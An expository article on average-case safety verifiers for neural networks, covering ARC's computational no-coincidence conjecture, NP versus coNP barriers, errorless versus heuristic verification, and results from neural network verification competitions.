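# How much error an average-case safety verifier can tolerate, and what less error costs

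## What an average-case verifier is and where its errors can fall

A safety verifier is an algorithm that checks a claim about how a neural network behaves. Given the network, including all its weights, and an explanation of how it works, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. An average-case verifier is allowed to be wrong about some networks, as long as those networks are rare. Researchers settle for this because complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need, gives strong reasons to doubt that a fast verifier can be right about every network. Anyone who relies on an average-case verifier has to decide how rare its mistakes must be. Making them rarer generally requires longer explanations or more computing time.

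### Networks, claims and explanations

A trained neural network is a fixed list of arithmetic steps. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A computer does this arithmetic on bits, so one can also write the network as a Boolean circuit, which is a diagram of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns input bits into output bits. Worst-case results that hold for circuits usually hold for networks too, but average-case results may not, because a typical circuit is very different from a typical trained network.

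The claims to be verified have the form "no input makes the network do X". A common example is robustness, the claim that changing each pixel's brightness by at most 1/255 cannot change the label the network gives a particular image. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) describe such claims geometrically in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. The permitted changes form a box around the image, the wrong answers form a region of outputs, and the question is whether the network maps any point in the box into that region.

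The verifier V takes a circuit or network C and an explanation π, which is a string of text. This setup comes from *A computational no-coincidence principle*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. ARC wants both V's running time and π's length to grow at most polynomially with the size of C. The explanation need not be a proof. People also need not be able to read it, because ARC thinks it is unsafe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will make sense to humans.

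Two properties describe an ideal verifier. It is *complete* if every true claim has some explanation that makes it accept. It is *sound* if no explanation, however cunning, makes it accept a false claim. A failure of completeness is a missing proof, and a failure of soundness is a false acceptance. (Engineers who build verification tools use "complete" differently, for a tool that settles every question given unlimited time.)

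### Why a perfect verifier probably does not exist

NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A list of 300 names proves that the answer is yes, and checking it means looking up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

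The class coNP contains the opposite claims, such as "no 300 users are all friends with one another". A single group of 300 mutual friends would disprove this claim, but nobody knows of a kind of short proof that exists for every true claim of this type.

A safety claim of the form "no input makes the network do X" belongs to the class coNP. The opposite claim, "some input makes the network do X", has an obvious short proof, namely the input, which anyone can run through the network. The safety claim has no obvious short proof. Deciding such claims is coNP-complete, which means that they are in coNP and that any other coNP claim can be quickly translated into one of them that is true exactly when the original is true. This holds even for very small networks. Bournez and colleagues proved the hardness for ReLU networks only four neurons wide, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification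 of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proved it for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. The basic result is several years older, though its early proofs had gaps, which *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repaired. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reaches the same classification for properties other than robustness, namely monotonicity, counterfactual fairness and resistance to inversion.

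Suppose that every true safety claim had a short explanation that a fast, perfectly sound verifier could check. Any coNP claim, such as the one about Facebook, could be translated into a safety claim about a network, and the explanation for that network would then serve as a short proof of the original claim. Everything in coNP would therefore lie in NP, and the same argument with "yes" and "no" swapped shows that everything in NP would lie in coNP. The two classes would then be equal, which most complexity theorists believe to be false. ARC notes that its own conjecture, which requires a verifier to reject 99% of random circuits, would be equivalent to NP = coNP if the figure were 100%.

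This barrier is widely believed but unproven. A proof that NP and coNP differ would also prove that P differs from NP, where P is the class of questions that a computer can settle quickly without being given a proof. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP is very likely true and that a proof is unlikely to come within a lifetime. The barrier also implies only that not every network has a short explanation. Most networks, or most of those that anyone would deploy, may still have one.

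### How far exact verification reaches today

Exact tools do well on small networks and narrow claims. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 93.8%. It proved 1,982 claims and refuted the other 1,182 with counterexamples.

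The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. The winner settled all 18 problems about it, but those problems concern only changes to the pixels of given images. On two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, the winner settled 61.5% of the problems, from a set whose designers had removed the easy cases. The sentence classifier in the competition has about 4,000 parameters. Architecture and the breadth of the claim therefore seem to matter at least as much as size. Size matters too, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks of more than a few million neurons as still a challenge. None of these results is close to a claim about everything a large language model might do.

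Most of these tools search for a proof themselves instead of being given an explanation. The closest current equivalent to the verifier V is a proof checker, a small separate program that checks the proof a tool has produced. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that the advantage is having to trust only the checker, not the large, heavily optimised tool. The competition does not yet require such proofs for claims that hold, although Ladner and colleagues describe this as a long-term goal.

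Tools that are exact in theory also make mistakes. The organisers marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. This was about 3% of the answers it gave, compared with a single such answer from the winner.

### Error over networks, over inputs and over coin tosses

A toy example helps distinguish three kinds of error. Let C be a circuit with 20 input bits and one output bit, where an output of 1 counts as misbehaviour. Exactly three of its 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs produce a 1, so the claim "no input makes C output 1" is false.

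The **instance error** ε is the share of circuits drawn from a stated distribution that V gets wrong. If V errs on 10 circuits in every 1,000, ε is 1%. Accepting the claim about C counts as one mistake, just as it would if C had half a million bad inputs instead of a few.

**Input error (p).** If C is held fixed and all inputs are equally likely, C misbehaves with probability 3/1,048,576, or about one time in 350,000. The claim itself can tolerate this by stating that "at most one input in 100,000 makes C output 1". That weaker claim is true, so a verifier that accepts it makes no mistake, even though C will still sometimes misbehave. The input error p is the amount of misbehaviour that an accepted claim allows. A person setting a standard has to fix p and ε separately, because a verifier could be right about every network but certify only a large p, or certify p = 0 and be wrong about one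 network in ten. Part of ARC's recent work concerns a single network and its many inputs. *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs.

**Error over coin tosses.** A verifier may also use randomness. The crudest example ignores the explanation, runs C on random inputs and accepts if it never sees a 1. With 1,000 random inputs, it misses all three bad ones 99.7% of the time. With 1,048,576 random inputs it still misses them with probability of about e⁻³, or 5%, because random draws repeat some inputs and skip others. A second independent batch brings the figure down to 0.25% and a third to about 0.01%. (Trying each input once would cost no more than the first batch and leave no doubt. That is easy with 20 bits and hopeless with 300.)

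Repetition cures bad luck with the coins. It does nothing for a circuit that the verifier is bound to get wrong. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, draw this distinction for randomised algorithms in general, and their definition for algorithms that may give wrong answers, carried over to a verifier, reads:

Pr over circuits [ Pr over coin tosses [ V is wrong about C ] ≥ 1/4 ] ≤ ε

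The inner probability is over V's coin tosses. Running V many times and taking the majority answer shrinks the inner error exponentially with the number of runs, so the choice of 1/4 hardly matters. Repetition doesn't change the outer probability. If some explanation for C passes V's checks whatever the outcome of the coin tosses, V gives the same wrong answer on every run. The error over coin tosses is therefore usually easy to remove, and the difficult decisions concern ε and p. Whoever writes the explanation must commit to it before V tosses its coins, or they could tailor it to the checks V is about to make.

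### Proof length and running time

A verifier's efficiency depends on the length of the explanation it needs and the time it takes to check that explanation. For the toy circuit, the explanation could be a full table of outputs, which takes 128 kilobytes. V could recompute every entry, and its error would be zero. For a circuit with 300 input bits, such a table would have about 10⁹⁰ entries.

Real safety proofs avoid full tables but can grow similarly. A ReLU neuron is either off, with output zero, or on. When a verification tool cannot settle a claim directly, it splits the problem into those two cases and tries again. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the resulting proof as a tree, with a case split at every fork and a separate small proof at the end of every branch. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025)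 notes that the number of splits can be exponential in the number of neurons. If forty neurons all need splitting, the tree can have up to 2⁴⁰ branches, or about a trillion.

A short explanation may require a long computation, while a long one may need only a single quick pass. Neither the explanation's length nor the computation it requires includes the effort of finding the explanation, which the definition of NP ignores and which may well be the largest part of the work in practice.

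### Why the distribution has to come first

"Right in 99% of cases" has no meaning unless we know how the cases arise. For example, a verifier that accepts every claim is worthless, but its error rate still depends on which claims it is given. The 2026 competition included 194 claims about networks for database and video-streaming systems. The winning tool proved all of them, so the worthless verifier has 0% error on that set. The competition also included 50 monotonicity claims about aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Ladner and colleagues list counterexamples to all 50, so the same verifier has 100% error there.

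Bogdanov and Trevisan define an average-case problem as a question paired with a distribution over its instances. An algorithm does well if the instances it handles badly are improbable under that distribution. They also present a theorem, due to Levin and to Li and Vitányi, that shows how much the choice of distribution matters. It uses a distribution in which an instance's probability halves with every extra bit in its shortest possible description, so simple instances are common and patternless ones are rare. Under this distribution, an algorithm that errs with probability at most 1/n³ on instances of length n yields an algorithm that never errs.

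The same reasoning applies to a verifier. The phrase "the first circuit of length n, in alphabetical order, that V gets wrong" identifies a single circuit, and writing it down takes little more than the roughly log n bits needed to state n. A description this short gives the circuit a probability close to 1/n, which for large n is far more than 1/n³. A verifier with ε below 1/n³ therefore cannot make even one mistake, and the NP versus coNP barrier returns in full. The distribution is artificial and may be impossible to sample from, but because of it we can't claim that average-case verification is easier for every distribution.

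The input error p also depends on the input distribution. If all inputs are equally likely, the toy circuit misbehaves once in 350,000 uses. If one of the three bad inputs makes up a quarter of its real traffic, it misbehaves a quarter of the time. An attacker who knows those inputs can make it misbehave at will.

The hard part of defining ε is finding a distribution that is precise enough for mathematics and close enough to practice. ARC counts errors over circuits with random wiring and gates, which makes the problem mathematically clean, but nobody deploys such circuits. Training selects networks for their performance, so an error rate of 1% over random circuits does not limit the error rate over trained networks.

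## Writing down what the verifier must accept and reject

ARC's *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is an example of a complete specification. In a few lines, ARC specifies the circuits, the claim about them, the distribution and the permitted error, and conjectures that some verifier meets these requirements. ARC dropped two earlier drafts, each of which had a fault that would have settled the conjecture for reasons unrelated to explanations. A specification for real networks could easily have the same faults.

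### The conjecture

The circuits are *reversible*, meaning that every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so one can compute a circuit's input from its output. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits, where n can be any whole number. ARC suggests drawing a random circuit by stacking n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into n groups of three and applies a gate to each group, chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible three-bit gates.

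P(C) is the claim that a circuit C never maps an input ending in n zeros to an output that also ends in n zeros. A circuit that flips every bit satisfies P because it turns those zeros into ones, while a circuit that leaves every bit unchanged violates P.

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V with these two properties:

- For every C that satisfies P, some explanation π, of length polynomial in the size of C, makes V accept.
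- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Every true claim must therefore have a proof π that V accepts, but V may accept false claims about up to 1% of random circuits. ARC suspects that the length of π needs to grow only slightly faster than the size of the circuit.

Read literally, the 99% covers all random circuits, including those that satisfy P. V has to accept those, so if 5% of random circuits satisfied P, no verifier could have both properties. ARC researcher Jacob Hilton thinks it very likely that the share satisfying P shrinks towards zero as n grows. In that case it makes no difference whether the 99% covers all circuits or only those that violate P. Hilton thinks ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if the share did not shrink.

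### The odds of satisfying P by luck

ARC chose P because a circuit should almost never satisfy it by accident. We can estimate the odds by treating a random circuit as a completely random permutation of the 2³ⁿ strings of 3n bits. Researchers conjecture that random reversible circuits with somewhat more than n layers are hard to tell apart from such permutations.

An input that ends in n zeros has 2n other bits, which can take any value, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs. Each of them produces an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The expected number of violations is 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ, and if the inputs behave independently, the chance of no violation at all is

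(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, there are 1,048,576 inputs, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of violating P, so the expected number of violations is 1,024. The chance of none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Even odds like these don't rule out luck if there are enough circuits. There are (3n)!/(6ⁿ × n!) ways to sort 3n wires into groups of three, and 40,320ⁿ ways to choose the gates for one layer. With n² layers, this gives

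number of circuits = [(3n)! × 40,320ⁿ / (6ⁿ × n!)]^(n²)

Multiplying this number by the chance e^(−2ⁿ) gives the number of circuits that one would expect to satisfy P by luck.

| n | Number of circuits | Chance that one circuit satisfies P | Expected number of lucky circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁶⁴¹⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁹⁶⁹ |
| 15 | 10²²⁸⁰⁹ | 10⁻¹⁴²³¹ | 10⁸⁵⁷⁸ |
| 16 | 10²⁷⁹⁰⁷ | 10⁻²⁸⁴⁶² | 10⁻⁵⁵⁵ |
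| 17 | 10³³⁷²⁸ | 10⁻⁵⁶⁹²⁴ | 10⁻²³¹⁹⁶ |

Chance stops being a sufficient explanation at n = 16, where circuits have 48 wires and 256 layers. (The count ignores the order in which three wires enter a gate, because swapping them has the same effect as choosing a different gate. Counting every order separately moves the threshold to n = 17.) Beyond the threshold the gap widens quickly, because the logarithm of the number of circuits grows roughly like n³ log n, while 2ⁿ doubles each time n increases by 1.

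Some large circuits still satisfy P, such as the one that flips every bit. Luck isn't a plausible explanation for these, so ARC infers that each has some special structure that explains why it satisfies P, and conjectures that a short text is always enough to show V this structure. The inference isn't a proof, because it treats circuits as random rearrangements, and the circuits that satisfy P are the ones most likely to violate that assumption.

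### Why 100% would be too much to ask

A verifier with no false acceptances would run into the NP versus coNP barrier if deciding P is coNP-complete. Deciding P is in coNP because a single bad input refutes P(C), and ARC shows by a reduction from circuit satisfiability that it is also coNP-hard.

An instance of circuit satisfiability is an ordinary Boolean circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, and the question is whether any input makes D output 1. D might, for example, check whether its input lists 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Split the 3n wires of a reversible circuit into three blocks of n bits, called x, y and z, and define a circuit C′ by

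C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z) if D(x) = 1

C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z̄) if D(x) = 0

where z̄ is z with every bit flipped. C′ is reversible, because x comes out unchanged, so anyone can recompute D(x) and undo the flip if there was one.

When the input z is all zeros and D(x) = 1, z comes out as zeros and C′ violates P. If D(x) = 0, z comes out as ones, so this input does not violate P. C′ therefore satisfies P exactly when D never outputs 1, meaning D is *un*satisfiable. ARC's footnote mistakenly ends with "satisfiable". Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, so deciding P is also coNP-complete, and a perfect verifier for it would make NP equal coNP.

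These formulas do not specify how to build C′ from three-bit gates. Computing D(x) usually takes scratch wires that start at zero, but the y wires may start with any value. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, faced a similar complication when deciding whether two reversible circuits agree on every wire, including scratch wires. That problem is coNP-complete for the usual gate sets, so the missing step is probably not a serious gap.

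At 99% the argument no longer works. C′ looks nothing like a random circuit, since two thirds of its wires come out unchanged. V could wrongly accept every C′ that comes from a satisfiable D and still use almost none of its 1% error allowance. So V only has to detect something about C that random circuits almost never have and that might make P true, without determining whether P(C) is true. For instance, V could begin by counting the gates of each type and accept any circuit with a very unusual mix. This is how ARC's researchers can believe both that the conjecture is true and that NP and coNP differ.

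### Two abandoned drafts and a loophole

In ARC's first draft, C was an ordinary circuit with n input bits and one output bit, and the claim was that C outputs 1 on every input. A verifier can pass this test without reading any explanation, by running C on seven inputs fixed in advance and accepting if all seven outputs are 1. It accepts every true claim, and if random circuits behave like random functions, it accepts only one in 2⁷ = 128 of them, or 0.8%. The draft would therefore have been true, but for a reason unrelated to structure.

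Ordinary random circuits often don't behave like random functions, which causes the opposite problem. When these circuits have many layers, most of them compute a constant, either 0 or 1. If close to half of them always output 1, V has to accept close to half of all circuits and can't meet the 99% condition.

In the second draft, C had 2n input bits and n output bits, and the claim was that C never outputs all zeros. This defeats the sampling trick, because a random function outputs all zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ on each input. For n = 100, a verifier would need about 10³⁰ runs to expect to see it once. But the circuits were still prone to being constant. So ARC moved to reversible circuits, which cannot be constant because different inputs always give different outputs. ARC acknowledges that a cleverer way of sampling might defeat the current version too, in which case it would revise the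 statement.

The choice of gates can also make the specification trivial. A Toffoli gate, a standard building block for reversible circuits, flips its third bit if the first two are both 1, so it leaves 000 unchanged. A circuit made only of Toffoli gates therefore maps the all-zeros input to the all-zeros output, which violates P. With only such circuits, there are no true claims to accept, so a verifier that always rejects meets both requirements and the conjecture is trivially true. ARC's own distribution avoids this problem because only one in eight of its 40,320 gates maps 000 to 000, but looser descriptions do not. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*, for instance, gives circuits of Toffoli gates as an example of the conjecture's random circuits. Adding gates that flip a single bit would fix the problem.

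None of these faults is related to the 99% figure, which ARC picked for convenience. Before debating the percentage, anyone drafting a similar standard for real networks should check whether a verifier could meet it by always giving the same answer or by just running the network a few times.

### A version for neural networks

Random reversible circuits may differ from neural networks in ways that matter, so Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, prefers a version about networks, which he credits to ARC's founder Paul Christiano. The network takes 2n bits and outputs n numbers. An input that makes all n numbers negative stands for a catastrophe, and the claim is that every input gives at least one positive number. In a random network, each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution. If each output is equally likely to be positive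 or negative, a given input is catastrophic with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are again 2²ⁿ inputs, so the chance that a random network is safe by luck is again about e^(−2ⁿ).

Constant functions are a problem here too. Depending on the *activation function*, the simple function that each neuron applies to its sum, a random network can end up giving nearly the same output whatever its input. Aaronson and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, worked out when this happens for networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep. The outputs for two different inputs quickly become uncorrelated if, and only if, the activation function averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. The ReLU fails because it is never negative. Its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and subtracting that constant repairs it. (Aaronson's post gives the constant as 1/√π, which is the average for inputs with variance 2 instead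 of 1.)

This result makes the question well posed for some random networks but doesn't answer it. This form of the conjecture makes little sense for plain ReLU networks with random weights.

### The case for the conjecture

The conjecture takes its name from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. Gowers wanted to explain why mathematicians feel sure of some statements that nobody has proved. Most believe, for example, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. It would be an outrageous coincidence if the digit 3 made up 11% of it.

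The reason can be an informal explanation rather than a proof. ARC calls such explanations heuristic arguments and wants V to accept them. For example, as you count upward, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave remainder 1, a pattern called Chebyshev's bias. Mathematicians have long had a convincing informal explanation for this, but the only proof that ARC could point to assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

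ARC has also examined small reversible circuits chosen at random from those that satisfy P. In each case, the reason the circuit satisfied P was obvious at a glance. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since structure that is obvious in a small circuit might be very hard to describe in a large one. ARC acknowledges that the experiments don't settle the question for large circuits, and its confidence is based mostly on Gowers's intuition. It has proved a similar principle for counting triangles in graphs, but considers that setting too simple to provide much evidence.

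### The case against it

ARC says that many theoretical computer scientists expect the conjecture to be false. One objection is that many mathematical truths have no short explanation. Gödel's speed-up theorem implies that some statements provable in a given formal system have only astronomically long proofs in that system, and critics expect any system of heuristic arguments to have the same weakness. Another objection draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that for many simple programs there is no quicker way to learn what they will do than to run them. If such a program stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no explanation beyond the run itself.

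Hilton replies that facts like this need no explanation unless they are surprising. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. If each possibility has a 1% chance of being true, about ten of them will be true by luck. There would be something to explain only if many more than ten were true. This seems a good answer to the point about irreducibility, because P is so unlikely that from n = 16 onwards we wouldn't expect any circuit to satisfy it by luck.

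Gödel's theorem is also a weaker objection to the conjecture than to the informal principle. A circuit could treat its input as a supposed proof that 0 = 1 and violate P only if the proof is valid. If mathematics is consistent, this circuit satisfies P, though there may be no short proof that it does. V can still accept it, because a circuit that checks proofs is obviously not random, and π only has to point that out. It remains doubtful whether one fixed verifier can recognise *every* kind of structure that might make P true.

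Aaronson is sceptical on this point because he suspects that when a network has the unlikely property, it may typically have it for some inscrutable, obfuscated reason. Obfuscating a program means making its workings unreadable without changing what it does, and most cryptographers believe that strong forms of this are possible. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore obfuscating circuits through many small random changes, each of which preserves what the circuit does. Enough of these changes to the circuit that flips every bit might produce a circuit that nobody could tell from a random one.

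Even that would not be a counterexample, because V also receives an explanation π, which can list the changes in reverse order. V undoes them one at a time, checking that each step preserves the circuit's function, until it reaches the plain bit-flipping circuit. If the scrambling took a polynomial number of steps, π has polynomial length. Only circuits that satisfy P and have no short list of such changes could refute the conjecture.

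For trained networks, ARC hopes to record structure as it enters the weights during training, because the finished weights alone might be unreadable, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers. The researcher also writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into a usable explanation, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

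### Why the conjecture is hard to settle

If NP equals coNP, every true P(C) has a short proof, so a perfect verifier exists and the conjecture holds. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P (here the class of quickly solvable problems, not the property of circuits) differs from NP. De Bona makes this point in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), and is inclined to think the conjecture is false but very hard to disprove.

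A proof may be no easier to find. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because it sees no way to rule out that some circuit satisfies P by chance. But ARC thinks someone could find a specific verifier that probably works. Critics could then challenge it by looking for circuits that satisfy P but have no explanation the verifier accepts, or by showing that it accepts too many random circuits.

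The difficulty of disproving the conjecture protects it less than it did a year ago. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP and VNP differ, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that theorists have regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. A *conditional* disproof would also avoid this difficulty. Showing that the conjecture fails if P ≠ NP, or if a stronger assumption from cryptography holds, would be enough to change most researchers' minds.

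No proof or disproof appears to have come out by early December 2026, but one could have gone unnoticed. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on 6 October alone, and Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had understood hardly any of the proofs.

ARC made a related conjecture that analysing how a computation works can always estimate its average output slightly better than running it on random inputs. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to one formulation, which makes the general conjecture very likely false. They consider this only a small setback for ARC's more basic conjectures, including the weaker one that such analysis can always at least match random sampling. They also regret spending about a person-year on a formal problem that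 AI was likely to be able to solve soon. The no-coincidence conjecture is a formal problem too, and ARC has said that if that conjecture turns out to be false, it may stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

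## Choosing which kind of mistake to allow

ARC's conjecture allows a few false acceptances but no missing proofs. A standard could instead forbid false acceptances and leave some true claims without a working explanation. Complexity theorists face much the same choice with ordinary average-case algorithms, which can either answer "don't know" or give wrong answers on instances they can't solve.

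### Errorless and heuristic algorithms

Take a yes-or-no question L and a distribution over its instances of size n. Bogdanov and Trevisan define an *errorless heuristic scheme* as an algorithm A that receives an instance x and a permitted failure rate ε, and meets these conditions:

- For every x that can occur, A outputs either the correct answer L(x) or "don't know".
- Pr over x [ A outputs "don't know" ] ≤ ε
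- A runs for at most p(n/ε) steps, where p is a fixed polynomial.

A *heuristic scheme* has the same time limit, but it only has to satisfy Pr over x [ A's output ≠ L(x) ] ≤ ε. When it fails, it can give a wrong answer with no sign that the answer is wrong.

The time limit increases as the allowed error ε decreases. If p(n/ε) is (n/ε)², for example, cutting ε from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the permitted running time by 100. ARC's conjecture is less demanding in this respect, because it fixes ε at 1% and does not require a way to lower it.

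A "don't know" often means that the algorithm ran out of time. Suppose an algorithm is always right but very slow on a few instances. Stopping it after a set number of steps, and answering "don't know" if it has not finished, gives an errorless scheme, provided that slower instances are correspondingly rarer. Bogdanov and Trevisan show that an errorless scheme can also be turned back into an algorithm that is always right, by running it with ε = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on until it gives an answer. A user who gets a wrong answer has no reason to try again, but one who gets "don't know" can keep trying and will eventually learn the truth, though it may take exponential time.

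Any errorless algorithm becomes a heuristic one if it guesses instead of answering "don't know". If it guesses by tossing a coin, about half the guesses are wrong, so a "don't know" rate of ε becomes an error rate of about ε/2. Turning a heuristic algorithm into an errorless one is much harder.

### An algorithm that is nearly always right and certifies nothing

The University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 11* (2023) illustrates the difference with groups of mutual friends, which graph theorists call cliques. Imagine a network of 1,024 users in which a coin toss decides whether each pair are friends. The expected number of groups of ten mutual friends is

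C(1,024, 10) × 2⁻⁴⁵ ≈ 9.5 billion

where C(1,024, 10) counts the possible groups of ten, and each group has 45 pairs that must all be friends. In large networks of this kind, a group of log₂ n mutual friends exists with a probability of more than 99%. An algorithm that always answers "yes" is therefore right on more than 99% of random networks without looking at any of them.

An errorless algorithm for slightly smaller groups, of 0.99 log₂ n users, has to search for one. It picks a user, discards everyone who is not that user's friend, and repeats this among those who remain. Each step roughly halves the number of candidates, so the algorithm can usually take about log₂ n steps. If it finds a large enough group, it answers "yes" and can list the members. Otherwise it answers "don't know".

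Safety claims resemble the opposite statement, that *no* k users are all friends. For k = 21 in the same network, the expected number of groups of 21 mutual friends is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰, so an algorithm that always answers "no such group" is wrong on fewer than one random network in 10¹⁹. The algorithm would give the same answer if someone deliberately made 21 users friends with one another, so a tiny instance error does not show that a verifier has checked anything.

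An algorithm can establish the claim without error for much larger groups. It writes the friendships as a square matrix, with +1 for friends and −1 for strangers, and computes the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the network contains a group of k mutual friends, this norm is at least k. In a random network of n users, the norm is almost always at most 10√n, which is 320 for 1,024 users. If the norm is within that bound, the algorithm certifies that no group of 321 exists, and otherwise it outputs "don't know".

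For a million users, the answer "no such group" is nearly always right once k exceeds about 40, but the spectral method, with this bound, needs k to be around 10,000. In 2023, nobody knew of an efficient errorless method for most of the range in between.

### Why repetition does not help

Repeating a randomised algorithm a modest number of times makes the error from its coin tosses very small. If the algorithm is wrong about an instance with probability 1/4, the majority answer of 101 independent runs is wrong with probability less than one in a million, and doubling the number of runs brings this below one in a trillion. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a similar rule for errorless algorithms, which is to answer "don't know" if more than a third of the runs do, and otherwise to take the majority of the remaining answers.

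The algorithm that always returns "no such group" uses no randomness, so all 101 runs give the same answer. Lowering its instance error requires a better algorithm or some special property of the problem. For this reason, as noted in the University of Ottawa lecture, the problem's definition must include the permitted share of bad instances.

### The two kinds of verifier

A verifier may reject a true claim because the explanation is bad or because no good explanation exists. Rejection therefore means "don't know", and only a counterexample shows that the claim is false.

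| | ARC's verifier | Errorless verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | Some explanation always works | Sometimes no explanation works |
| The claim is false | An explanation may work, for at most 1% of random circuits | No explanation ever works |
| What a user can conclude from acceptance | There is good reason to think the claim may be true | The claim is true |

A verifier that makes neither kind of mistake would run into the NP versus coNP barrier, so a standard has to permit at least one kind.

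The errorless standard needs a different distribution from ARC's. Almost no random reversible circuit satisfies P, so a verifier that rejects everything lacks proofs for only a tiny fraction of circuits. It also never accepts a false claim, so it counts as errorless even though it is useless. A sensible errorless standard would count missing proofs only among true claims, for instance by requiring a working explanation for at least 95% of safe networks. Likewise, a standard that allows false acceptances needs to count them among false claims.

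Today's exact verification tools aim for the errorless standard, and their users know which problems a tool has left unsettled.

Explanations can help an errorless verifier even if their source is unreliable. In the lecture's example, random 3SAT, the claim is that no true-or-false setting of n variables satisfies all of m randomly chosen constraints on three variables each. Once m exceeds 6n, nearly all such claims are true, but proving a particular one is hard. The best errorless algorithms in the lecture need about n^1.5 constraints without a certificate. Feige, Kim and Ofek found one that needs only about n^1.4 if it also receives a short certificate, and no certificate can make it accept a false claim. For a million variables, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number of constraints needed from a billion to 250 million.

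### Where ARC's verifier makes its mistakes

ARC considers some false acceptances inevitable. Its example is a reversible circuit that leaves the first n bits of its input unchanged and scrambles the other 2n bits with no discernible pattern. As before, the circuit satisfies P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros. Their first ten bits pass straight through the circuit and do not affect the last ten bits of the output. Only the middle ten bits matter, which leaves 1,024 cases. Each case violates P with probability 1/1,024, so the chance that none does is

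(1 − 1/1,024)^1,024 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

The expected number of violating inputs is 1,024 for both the ordinary random circuit and the circuit with idle wires. In the ordinary circuit, violations occur almost independently, so the chance of having none is only e⁻¹⁰²⁴. In the circuit with idle wires, they come in blocks of 1,024, because each bad setting of the middle bits stays bad whatever the first ten bits are. The expected number of blocks is therefore one, and it is quite normal to have none.

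About 37% of these circuits therefore satisfy P, and V must be able to accept all of them. The other 63% look the same. With n = 10, V could tell them apart by trying all 1,024 cases, but with n = 100 it would have to try about 10³⁰. ARC concludes that pointing out the idle wires ought to be enough to make V accept, in which case V also accepts the 63% that violate P. Nobody has proved that a cleverer explanation couldn't separate the two groups, but the scrambled part of the circuit has no obvious structure that one could use.

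These mistakes account for almost none of the 1% error allowed to V. A random circuit with 30 wires preserves the first ten bits of any given input with probability about 1/1,024, and to belong to this family it would have to do so for all of its roughly one billion inputs. V can therefore misjudge about 63% of circuits with idle wires while misjudging less than 1% of random circuits.

V accepts a circuit when it finds structure that could plausibly make P(C) true, so the circuits it wrongly accepts have such structure but still violate P. Trained networks have a lot of structure, so V's error rate on them could be far above 1%. In ARC's terms, acceptance means that there is compelling evidence that P(C) *may* be true. In the example, acceptance raises the probability from almost zero to 37%, which is strong evidence but still too low a probability to certify safety.

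An errorless verifier would probably accept none of these circuits when n is large, because proving P seems to require checking the cases one by one. The 37% that satisfy P would then have no proof that the verifier accepts.

### Which mistake is worse for safety

The main argument for an errorless verifier is that people can see its failures. A developer who cannot get a network certified can retrain it, make a narrower claim, add other safeguards or decide not to deploy it. A false acceptance looks like a correct one, so nobody knows to respond.

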